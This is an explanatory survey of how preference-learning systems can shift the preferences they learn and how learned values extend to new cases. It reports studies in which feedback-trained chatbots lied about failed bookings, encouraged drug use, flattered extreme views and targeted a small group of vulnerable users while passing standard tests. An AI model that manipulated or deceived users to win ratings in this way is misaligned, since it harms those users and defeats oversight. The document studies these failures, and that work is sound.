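When a network labels a photo of a dog "cat", the correct label is still "dog", so an engineer can find the mistake later and count it. But a music service that labels someone a jazz fan will play her more jazz, and after a few months she may like jazz more than she used to, partly because of the label. A chatbot that advises a man about a quarrel with his sister can likewise change how much he wants to make up with her.

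In the formula for true risk, every example comes from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$, whichever classifier is in use. Preferences that drift by themselves already strain that assumption. When the system's own output changes people's preferences, the distribution depends on the learner, so changing the learner also changes the correct answers.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. One of their examples is a bank that expects a customer to default, charges him a higher interest rate, and so makes him more likely to default. They write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using a model with those weights. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

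$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,]$$

Here $Z$ is an example with its label and $\ell$ is the loss. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. Finding one is hard, because engineers rarely know in advance how people will react to a model they haven't released. What they usually do is retrain. They collect data while the current model is in use, fit a new model to those data, release it and repeat:

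$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,]$$

If this step returns the model it started with, the model is performatively stable.

A stable model is not necessarily optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to a music listener. Without the model's influence, she enjoys 70% of jazz tracks and 30% of rock tracks. The model predicts that she will enjoy a jazz track with probability $0.5+\theta$ and a rock track with probability $0.5-\theta$. Its predictions influence her slightly, so her actual probabilities are $0.7+0.2\theta$ for jazz and $0.3-0.2\theta$ for rock.

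A model trained before it has any influence learns $\theta = 0.2$ and predicts that she will enjoy 70% of jazz tracks. Once the model is in use, she enjoys 74% of them. Retraining gives $\theta = 0.24$, which raises the share she enjoys to 74.8%, and further rounds converge to $\theta = 0.25$. At that point the model predicts 75%, which matches the share she enjoys, so retraining no longer changes it.

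With squared error as the loss, the performative risk in this example is $0.25 - 0.4\theta + 0.6\theta^2$. It is 0.1875 at the stable point and reaches its minimum of 0.1833 at $\theta = 1/3$. The optimal model predicts that she will enjoy 83% of jazz tracks, when she actually enjoys about 77%. Overpredicting lowers the loss because it makes her taste more one-sided, and one-sided tastes are easier to predict. The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes this loss, which doesn't measure whether she is better off enjoying 70% of jazz tracks or 77%.

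Retraining is certain to settle only if people react mildly enough. The condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the weights move by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the weights or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the listener the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that under similar conditions the stable and optimal models lie close together when $\varepsilon$ is small.

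If people react more strongly to the model's predictions, retraining may go on forever. For example, a contrarian might like a band only when the model predicts that he won't. If the model predicts dislike, he likes the band. Engineers then retrain the model to predict that he will like the band, and he stops liking it, so neither prediction stays correct.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions, because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the definitions so that the data depend on the network's predictions rather than directly on its weights. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. This is a bigger problem for preference learning, because a system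 that forecasts its users' choices very well may have learned their preferences or changed them to match its forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when engineers release it. Under this assumption, if the music service returned to its first model, the listener would return to her first tastes. People generally don't, so a fuller account has to track how a person's tastes have changed.

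### How many steps before influence pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preferences that the system can change. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The extended model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, $c$, which covers whatever affects how the person judges things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_c$, and the system's actions can change $c$ as well as the outside world.

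Their main example is Bob, who uses a recommender system. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. The two versions of Bob score these actions very differently:

| | Score from Bob as he naturally is | Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
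| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, with each step judged by the Bob of that moment. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, but every later one earns 100, because a different Bob is now judging. Over $H$ steps, showing them every time earns $100H - 200$ points and doing nothing earns $10H$:

| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
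|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Over three or more steps, influencing the user's preferences produces a higher total. A system that searches for the highest total will find this plan even if its designers never intended it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have much the same objective, because they maximize total clicks and each click depends on the user's preferences at the time.

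Carroll and colleagues object to using the total to justify converting Bob. Even if the numbers are right and the converted Bob gains more than the original Bob loses, comparing the gain with the loss treats a point for one Bob as worth the same as a point for the other, which many philosophers dispute. The college-admissions example needed the same assumption about different students. Using the total also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could block the conversion by scoring it −10,000, the converted Bob could respond with higher scores of his own, and this could continue indefinitely.

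### Holding people to what they first wanted

An alternative is to judge every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. This works if he starts as his natural self, because doing nothing then scores +10 per step and conspiracy theories score −100, so the system leaves him alone.

But the designers might learn Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The system would then show him conspiracy theories at every step. If some chance event restored his old preferences, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes, because it would still be using the preferences it learned earlier. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model is learned from a client with unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

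Retraining may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will say again that he wants more. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, a system that does what Bob currently asks has two stable points, where new data would only confirm the existing model. At one, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and never sees any, and at the other he likes them and sees nothing else.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also push them into a life they come to hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing poetry and it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this initial ambition will urge him to become one. Once he does, he hates it and scores it −10 at every step, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

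### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Current and initial preferences are two of eight possible objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | It pays to turn people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
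| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock preferences in or lead to lasting unhappiness |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on that course and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system leaves the development of their preferences unchanged | Often the system may do nothing at all |
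| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

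Final reward is the most permissive of these objectives. A system optimizing it converts Bob even when there is only one step, because Bob judges the outcome after he has become a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100 points. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary chatbot training somewhat resembles this objective, since annotators compare replies after reading them and a reply can affect how they judge it.

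The natural-shifts objective avoids lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This works for Bob, who would have stayed as he was. But Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet, so the system still urges him into a life he will hate. Privileged reward includes proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, and shares their difficulty in finding a single end point to reflection.

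In ParetoUD, the letters stand for "unambiguous desirability". Every version of the person whom the system could bring about has to rate its behaviour at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_c(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_c(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } c$$

$EU_c(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ according to version $c$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's natural self objects to every conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes.

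Even this test isn't always strict. In another example, Charlie drinks too little water by his own standards, and the system can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD selects the milder of two scare campaigns, and Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess.

These small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. In them, the designers already know what every version of Bob or Derek would say, so measuring preferences better wouldn't remove the conflict. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without first settling which version of the friend has authority. That is a fair point, but someone helping a friend normally has reasons to hold back other than a prediction of what the friend will later approve of.

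### What models have learned from users' feedback

Bob's recommender is hypothetical, but an early experiment tested whether language models would find such strategies on their own. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, other language models produced the users' ratings, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

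There were four kinds of conversation:

- People told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and gave good ratings if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- People asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- People were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
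- People asked political questions that revealed their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the rest suitable advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

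The obvious safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

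No human users took part in any of these experiments, so they can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour or how it would affect them. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes this limitation less important, because a small minority of susceptible users would be enough to produce the behaviour. They also cite another team's study, in which real annotators were susceptible to similar gaming in less serious tasks.

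### Measured changes in people

Later studies have measured people directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied how sycophantic replies, which flatter people or take their side, affect people seeking advice about a conflict. In one of its analyses, people who received such replies rated themselves 2.1 points higher on being in the right and 1.4 points lower on their likelihood of repairing the relationship. They also rated the replies' quality 0.6 points higher and their own likelihood of returning to the chatbot 0.8 points higher.

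Williams and colleagues' chatbots exploited this same tendency of people to give higher ratings to replies that changed their minds. A company that trained on those ratings would tend to get a more sycophantic model and, if this result holds outside the study, users who are less willing to make up after a quarrel. But the study measured only intentions, and some participants may have been in the right.

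*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for longer, through 12 sessions over three weeks, and reports the effect described in its title. This effect could matter more than a changed opinion about one quarrel, because it makes talking to people a less attractive alternative to the chatbot.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of a preference before and after use. Participants talked to an AI every day for about a month. The study assigned personal topics to some and non-personal topics to others, and let the rest choose. At the start and end, they said whom they would want to share personal matters with, and could name both an AI and a human.

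| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, day 1 | Would choose an AI, day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% in the group that discussed personal topics, but hardly changed in the group that discussed non-personal ones. The personal conversations therefore probably caused the shift, since a month of talking to an AI doesn't seem to be enough by itself. It is less clear whether the shift was bad. Some participants may have found that an AI was better at these conversations than they had assumed, much as people come to like a food by trying it.

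Shorter contact can also shift more general values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that a conversation of at most ten minutes temporarily shifted people's stated priorities towards values with a personal focus. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points larger than in a control group that saw considerations attributed to AI but had no conversation, which is a small-to-medium effect. The study can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time people spent thinking. Even a temporary shift may matter if the person makes a decision during the conversation, and other effects of talking to AI, including changes in conspiracy beliefs, have lasted much longer, according to the study.

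Some preferences appear to be steady. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had contributed to PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot answers on which Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested their method. It showed 530 of them the descriptions they had given about 22 months earlier of how they wanted an AI to behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing their old descriptions probably made people more likely to agree, and a broad request for honesty or politeness can stay the same even when many of a person's choices change. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that chatbots are changing everything their users want.

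None of these studies follows the whole loop, in which a system trains on feedback from real people, changes their preferences, and then trains again on feedback from the same people. The experiments on models show that training can find strategies for influencing users, and those on people show that conversations can shift some preferences. We do not yet know how strongly these two effects reinforce each other in products that people use for years.

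### Influence that people welcome

All help changes people to some extent. A good piano teacher changes what her pupils hear and enjoy, and a therapy client who still wants the same things in the same way afterwards may feel he has wasted his money. Carroll and colleagues make this point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which developers may build mainly to influence their users.

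Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people largely form their preferences by interacting with other people, tools and institutions. Schools deliberately encourage fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. For example, people favour a treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate. On this view, a preference learner that only asks questions can still influence the preferences it is learning. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences change, so that the changes are ones people endorse on reflection, rest on accurate beliefs and don't come from manipulation.

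This seems right, but a system also needs some way to tell the piano teacher from the conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues show why a formula applied to people's scores can't do this. In their example, Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores being nudged at +100 and being left alone at −100.

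Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the actions lead from one state to the other in the same way, so any objective that uses only the scores and transitions must treat Bob and Diana alike. It either changes both of them, which makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or changes neither, which leaves Diana on the sofa. Many people would want to avoid both outcomes.

One reply is that the description leaves out what makes the two cases different, such as the fact that Bob's new beliefs are false while Diana's energy is real. Designers could easily add that information for two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do it for a system that affects its users' hobbies, politics, friendships and travel plans all at once. A dog classifier doesn't need such information because it doesn't choose which animals should exist.

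### Looking less far ahead

Converting Bob benefits the system only from the third step, so designers might train systems to consider just one or two steps ahead. This helps because a system can't learn a plan that needs ten steps if training never rewards it for anything beyond the second, and because influence that lowers reward at first has less time to make up the loss.

But some influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait, but a longer horizon may prevent this. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, although they could also let the system learn how to make users addicted.

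The better choice can reverse twice as the horizon grows. In another of their examples, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gains 1 point per step. Influence is better for horizons from 6 to 15 steps and worse for any others. A designer who found harmful influence at 10 steps could remove it by shortening or lengthening the horizon enough, but wouldn't know what other kinds of influence the new horizon had made worthwhile.

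Williams and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on short horizons. Their chatbots learned to lie and manipulate in conversations that training treated as one or two steps long. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much, which they attribute to the weakness of their method. Short horizons probably prevent some slow, elaborate kinds of influence and make the system less useful, but they provide little protection when the feedback rewards flattery.

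### Charging the system for changes in people

Designers could instead subtract points when the system changes someone's preferences. Suppose the system loses $\lambda$ points for each step that begins with Bob as a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, converting him earns 70 points more than doing nothing and incurs the penalty twice, so any $\lambda$ above 35 prevents it. Longer horizons need a larger penalty, but 90 points is enough for any horizon, because each further conspiracy theory then earns a net 10 points, the same as doing nothing.

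A penalty of the same 90 points would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. A penalty on all change applies equally to welcome and unwelcome influence, and a large enough one becomes the constrained objective, which permits only inaction in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. The Kullback-Leibler penalty in chatbot training is not a substitute, because a policy can stay close to the starting policy and still change its users a great deal.

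The designers also have to know how people would have developed without the system. Comparing users with their earlier selves isn't enough, because preferences change anyway. A comparison group helps. In the month-long study, comparing the changes in the personal and non-personal groups suggests an effect of nearly 13 percentage points. But both groups used an AI daily, so neither shows how people would have changed without one. For a recommender system, it isn't obvious what doing nothing would mean, because every ordering of the posts will influence someone. Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of a default in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

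A penalty is still worth having for changes that almost nobody wants, such as growing dependence on the product. People have to list those changes before the penalty can be applied.

### Asking for permission

Consent seems like the natural way to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Diana might well agree to a trainer that nags her when she is tired, whereas Bob would refuse to let a recommender make him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score outcomes, not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest that adding people's preferences about their own preferences to the model could capture autonomy better.

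However, it matters a great deal when the system asks Bob, because after the change he will say that he is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Following the first instruction overrides a competent adult, but following the second makes the first pointless. The case is worse if the assistant had learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health earned better ratings than encouraging her to eat well, because it would then be partly responsible for her second instruction.

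People can also consent to a service without consenting to its effects on them. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, the support worked better for people who had chosen it, but preferences shifted towards AI even among people who hadn't.

A stricter form of consent would come before the influence and include a forecast of its effects. A company could tell new users that in one study, the share of people who would turn to an AI with a private matter rose by about 12 percentage points after a month of personal conversations, and ask whether they would mind changing in that way. It could ask again after they had spent some time away from the product. Bob would refuse when first asked. Derek, who already knows that poetry won't make him happy, might agree, and it is hard to say that a system would wrong him by acting on his consent. Diana's answer would depend on whether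 she was on the sofa or had just been for a run when the company asked.

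## Extending a learned preference to situations nobody has judged

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and every cat in its training photos is black and every dog is white. Two rules fit all the labels, one that sorts by species and one that sorts by colour. Colour is easier to find in pixels, so the network will probably learn that rule, and it will do perfectly on held-out photos from the same collection. The rules differ only on animals that the collection lacks:

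| Photo | Colour rule | Species rule |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | Cat | Cat |
| White dog | Dog | Dog |
| White cat | Dog | Cat |
| Black dog | Cat | Dog |

If a training set contains only black cats and white dogs, it can't show whether the engineers meant the classifier to sort by species or by colour, however many examples it has. But anyone can see that a white cat is a cat, and that one label rules out sorting by colour.

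The classifier fails because of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. The formula for true risk doesn't account for this shift because it is defined for old and new examples drawn from the same source $\mathcal{D}$. Engineers can repair the cat classifier because the missing answer exists and is easy to get, but a preference learner may receive cases for which people have no ready answer.

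### The chief executive and the teddies

Armstrong constructs such a case in *Beyond the human training distribution*. A company trains an AI chief executive to raise its share price, using examples of good and bad executive decisions and the price changes that followed. The designers have already prevented crude failures, such as hacking the stock ticker. The system switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions. It gives prototypes to the shareholders at their annual meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. But the shareholders now own the only such teddies. The teddies bring them status, listen supportively and run their social media accounts very well, all of which the system had planned.

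Armstrong tried to write the story so that it would seem neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous. He says he needs to think more and know more before judging it himself, for example about whether the teddies can suffer.

Armstrong finds two surprises in this example. The first is that the system has stopped raising the share price and found another way to benefit shareholders, which is unexpected but morally ordinary. Someone could estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare that with the lost share value. The second is that the system has created a new kind of being. Whether anyone should do this is harder to judge, because such beings fit no existing category. People will compare them to pets, servants or other uses of human tissue, and Armstrong accepts that their verdict may depend on which comparison they think of first.

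A reader of the post suggested that people could also judge the teddies by living with them. People would learn something that way, but a supportive companion that looks after its owner's reputation could easily change the owner's opinion of it, as Bob's recommender changed his opinion of conspiracy theories.

### When features that agreed come apart

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens in both surprises. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he defines it as the breakdown of the features or concepts that someone built a goal or reward function on. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept beyond the point where it breaks down.

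Some new cases are trivial to classify, such as a car in a new colour. The concept of energy changed under relativity but had one obvious successor. Temperature has at least two successors, because physicists now define it through energy and entropy, while the feeling of a hot day belongs to neuroscience. People's loyalties can also split. Armstrong's slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, mention a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person would not have had to rank these three commitments until Yugoslavia broke up.

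The slides also give a formal version. A generalised model is a triple

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{E}, Q)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of features, $\mathcal{E}$ a set of possible situations described by those features, and $Q$ a probability distribution over them. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, with $Q$ given by the ideal gas law. Adding the type of gas to $\mathcal{F}$ refines the model, so that "a litre of gas" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Physicists can then improve $Q$, because different gases depart from the ideal law in different ways. Armstrong thinks that most changes of model are a refinement followed by an improvement. A goal that mentions only "gas" may leave open which of the new cases it covers.

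Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define concept extrapolation for classifiers. Let $C$ be the concept that people mean. The learner has labelled examples from an old source $p_S$, where the label always matches $C$, and unlabelled examples from a new source $p_T$. It has to find a classifier $\theta$, with answers $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$, that has a low error on the new source:

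$$\epsilon_T^{C}(\theta) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p_T}\,[\,C(x) \neq \hat{y}_\theta(x)\,]$$

This is the true risk again, except that the test examples now come from an unlabelled source. If a second concept, such as colour, matches $C$ on every labelled example, the labels give no reason to prefer either. So the researchers first look for a set of classifiers, one for each concept that fits the labels, and leave the choice until later.

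### One candidate for each feature

Armstrong's simplest illustration uses pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other. In the training images, either both digits are zeros and the label is "zero", or both are ones and the label is "one". People see two features that predict the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the pixels contain hundreds. For example, the upper left curve of the top zero would also be enough to classify every image.

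The learner narrows these down by looking at new, unlabeled images. If many of them show a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, then the top and bottom digits no longer always match, but the left and right halves of each digit still do. The learner therefore trains two classifiers, one based on the top digit and one on the bottom, that agree on the old images and disagree on the mixed ones. A person then labels one mixed image, which shows which digit was meant. If the new images had instead joined the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, different candidates would have been useful. Armstrong's main lesson from working with images was that the new data determine which of the many possible extensions are worth considering.

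His other example is closer to a preference. A system gets its reward from images of faces, in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling one has "sad". The system then gains the ability to change the writing, so it can produce unsmiling faces with the word "happy", which earn full reward if the reward depends on the text. The learner should then generate two candidate rewards, one for the expression and one for the text, and a person can easily say that the expression is what should be rewarded.

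Even a smile may be the wrong sign of happiness, since people smile politely when they are miserable. If none of the new images separates smiles from happiness, nothing would lead the method to produce a candidate for happiness itself. Armstrong is hopeful that a system with a good model of the world would find one. Videos of happy people fit "this person is happy" less closely than they fit "this is a video of a smile", but far better than they fit stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proven.

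### Results with images

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, one of the first working methods of this kind. One of its motivating examples was a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A network could learn to look for the drain, and would then do worse on untreated patients.

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which works as a separate classifier. All the heads learn to match the labels on the old examples. On the new ones, training also minimises the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads:

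$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2)\;\|\;p(\hat{y}_1)\,p(\hat{y}_2)\,\big)$$

This measure is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's. If the new photos contain equal numbers of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs, a colour head and a species head score exactly zero. Rewarding disagreement alone would be a mistake, because a head that always gives the opposite of another's answer relies on the same feature. Finally, engineers label a few new examples where the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets the most right.

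One test of DivDis used photos of birds in which, during training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. Each method's score was its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Applying the selection step to an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, so most of the gain came from producing better candidates. With four labelled examples from the new source, DivDis also beat two other methods that had 128.

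Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that these results depend heavily on the unlabelled data. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains models to disagree as much as possible on new examples. DivDis worked best when the two features agreed on half of the new images, and D-BAT when they agreed on none. With other mixes, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. Using the second-best network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Producing more than two candidates didn't noticeably help. Benoit and colleagues also point out that choosing carefully can't help if the right candidate isn't in the set.

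The mix of new photos matters. If only 10 out of 100 show white cats or black dogs, the colour and species rules disagree on just those 10. But two independent heads that each answer "cat" half the time disagree on about 50. DivDis therefore pushes the heads to disagree on about 40 photos where both rules give the same answer, and at least one head must be wrong on each of those.

Daniels and colleagues designed their method, ACE, to avoid this. It requires only a lower bound on how often the concepts disagree. With a bound of 10%, ACE would pick the five photos most likely to be "cat" for the first head and "dog" for the second, and the five most likely to be the reverse. It then trains the heads to be more confident in those answers, leaves the other 90 photos alone, and picks again as the heads change.

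They tested ACE on the original version of the bird photos, in which a few training examples break the link between bird and background. Every training label named only the bird, and the researchers then scored each method on both the bird and the background:

| Method | Bird, all photos | Bird, worst combination | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
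| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE's advantage over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs, but it learned the background much better, so its two candidates were cleaner. The choice of bound made a difference of 17 points on the worst combination. The researchers suggest a way to estimate the bound from unlabelled data, though they set its threshold using information about the right answer. They also warn that heads can satisfy the training objective by disagreeing about some unrelated feature. (Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, partly funded the work and is seeking a patent on the method.)

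Their last experiment is closer to the problem of the smiling faces. A language model learns to predict measurements of an outcome, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The measurements are always right in the training cases, but in about a tenth of the new cases that look successful, someone has tampered with them, so the sensors report a diamond that isn't there. ACE distinguished real successes from faked ones almost as well as the best specialised method on this task, and beat the simpler baselines on a second one. However, the designers knew in advance that tampering only ever makes things look better, so they could take "no" as the intended answer wherever the candidates disagreed, without asking anyone.

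### Candidates inside a reward model

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, tried a related idea on reward models. They attached 100 heads to a reward model with two billion weights and trained them all on the same pooled comparisons. Random differences between the heads led them to different readings of the data. When a new user or task comes along, the method, called HyRe, counts each head's mistakes on a few labelled comparisons and sets its weight in the final score:

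$$w_k \propto e^{-\text{(mistakes made by head } k)}$$

A head that makes one mistake in five gets about 20 times the weight of a head that makes four, because $e^3 \approx 20$.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original model was right 88.4% of the time. Averaging the heads equally gave 87.1%, and weighting them using ten labelled comparisons from each dataset in the test gave 89.7%. The best possible weights, chosen using the test answers, would have given 93.1%, so there were considerably better ways to weight the heads than ten comparisons per dataset could identify.

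The method did less well when the heads had learned little that was useful for the new data. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the original model was right 52.2% of the time and HyRe raised this to 57.7%, whereas retraining on that kind of data reached 73.3%. On four datasets with other kinds of distribution shift, such as wildlife photos from unfamiliar cameras, HyRe did no better than averaging the heads equally. The researchers suggest that the heads had not learned the behaviour those datasets required.

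This limits what the result can show about new moral questions. HyRe is good at finding which of several existing opinions a particular user shares. The annotators haven't expressed any opinions about the teddies, so there may be no head worth finding.

### From equality to votes for women

Armstrong thinks values can still be extended tolerably well, even without a true essence of human values for a machine to discover. People form partial preferences in many real and imagined situations, and these preferences contradict one another. He argues that no theory guarantees either success or failure in extending them, so the question is mostly one for experiment.

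Armstrong's favourite example of success is the idea that "all men are created equal". The people who wrote this did not mean that women should vote, and he accepts that the later conclusion may hugely contradict what they intended. Yet he thinks the first idea led fairly directly to the second. People have strong instincts about fairness, but a storyteller can use them to make almost any division of goods look fair. From these confused instincts, societies built the simple principle of legal equality, which leaves many of the instincts out. They might have built a different principle from the same instincts.

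The example shows that a value can be extended to new cases without anyone first defining it completely, but it is weaker evidence that a machine could do the same. We call the extension a success by standards it helped to produce, and Armstrong says that judging whether a concept has extrapolated "well" relies on values that also have to extrapolate. Americans also took until 1920 to guarantee women the vote, after generations of argument in which the people affected could speak for themselves. Asking a person which meaning was intended would have failed, because the men who wrote the sentence in 1776 would probably have said that "men" did not include women voters.

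### Too many options

Armstrong says it is fairly easy, in his own formalism, to build examples where concept extrapolation succeeds and others where it can't. It fails mainly when there are too many options and too much to lose from a bad choice.

Filan pressed him on the number of options. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new record length almost every day, so almost every day is new in at least that respect. A person who has always wanted more money in the bank might want more regardless of the blockchain's length, or might want less once it passes a certain length. Both preferences fit everything the person has done so far. If a machine averages them, they cancel out and it infers that the person doesn't care how much money they have.

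Armstrong replied that values rarely reverse for no reason, and that people asked about such a reversal would say they didn't want it. A sudden reversal is also no better supported than a sudden doubling. He compared this to ordinary induction, in which nobody seriously expects emeralds to change colour on an arbitrary date. This seems a good answer for the blockchain, because everyone agrees that its length is irrelevant to what money is for. It helps less with the teddies, because people would disagree about whether it matters that their tissue came from humans. The machine therefore can't use a shared sense of relevance to discard the extra candidates.

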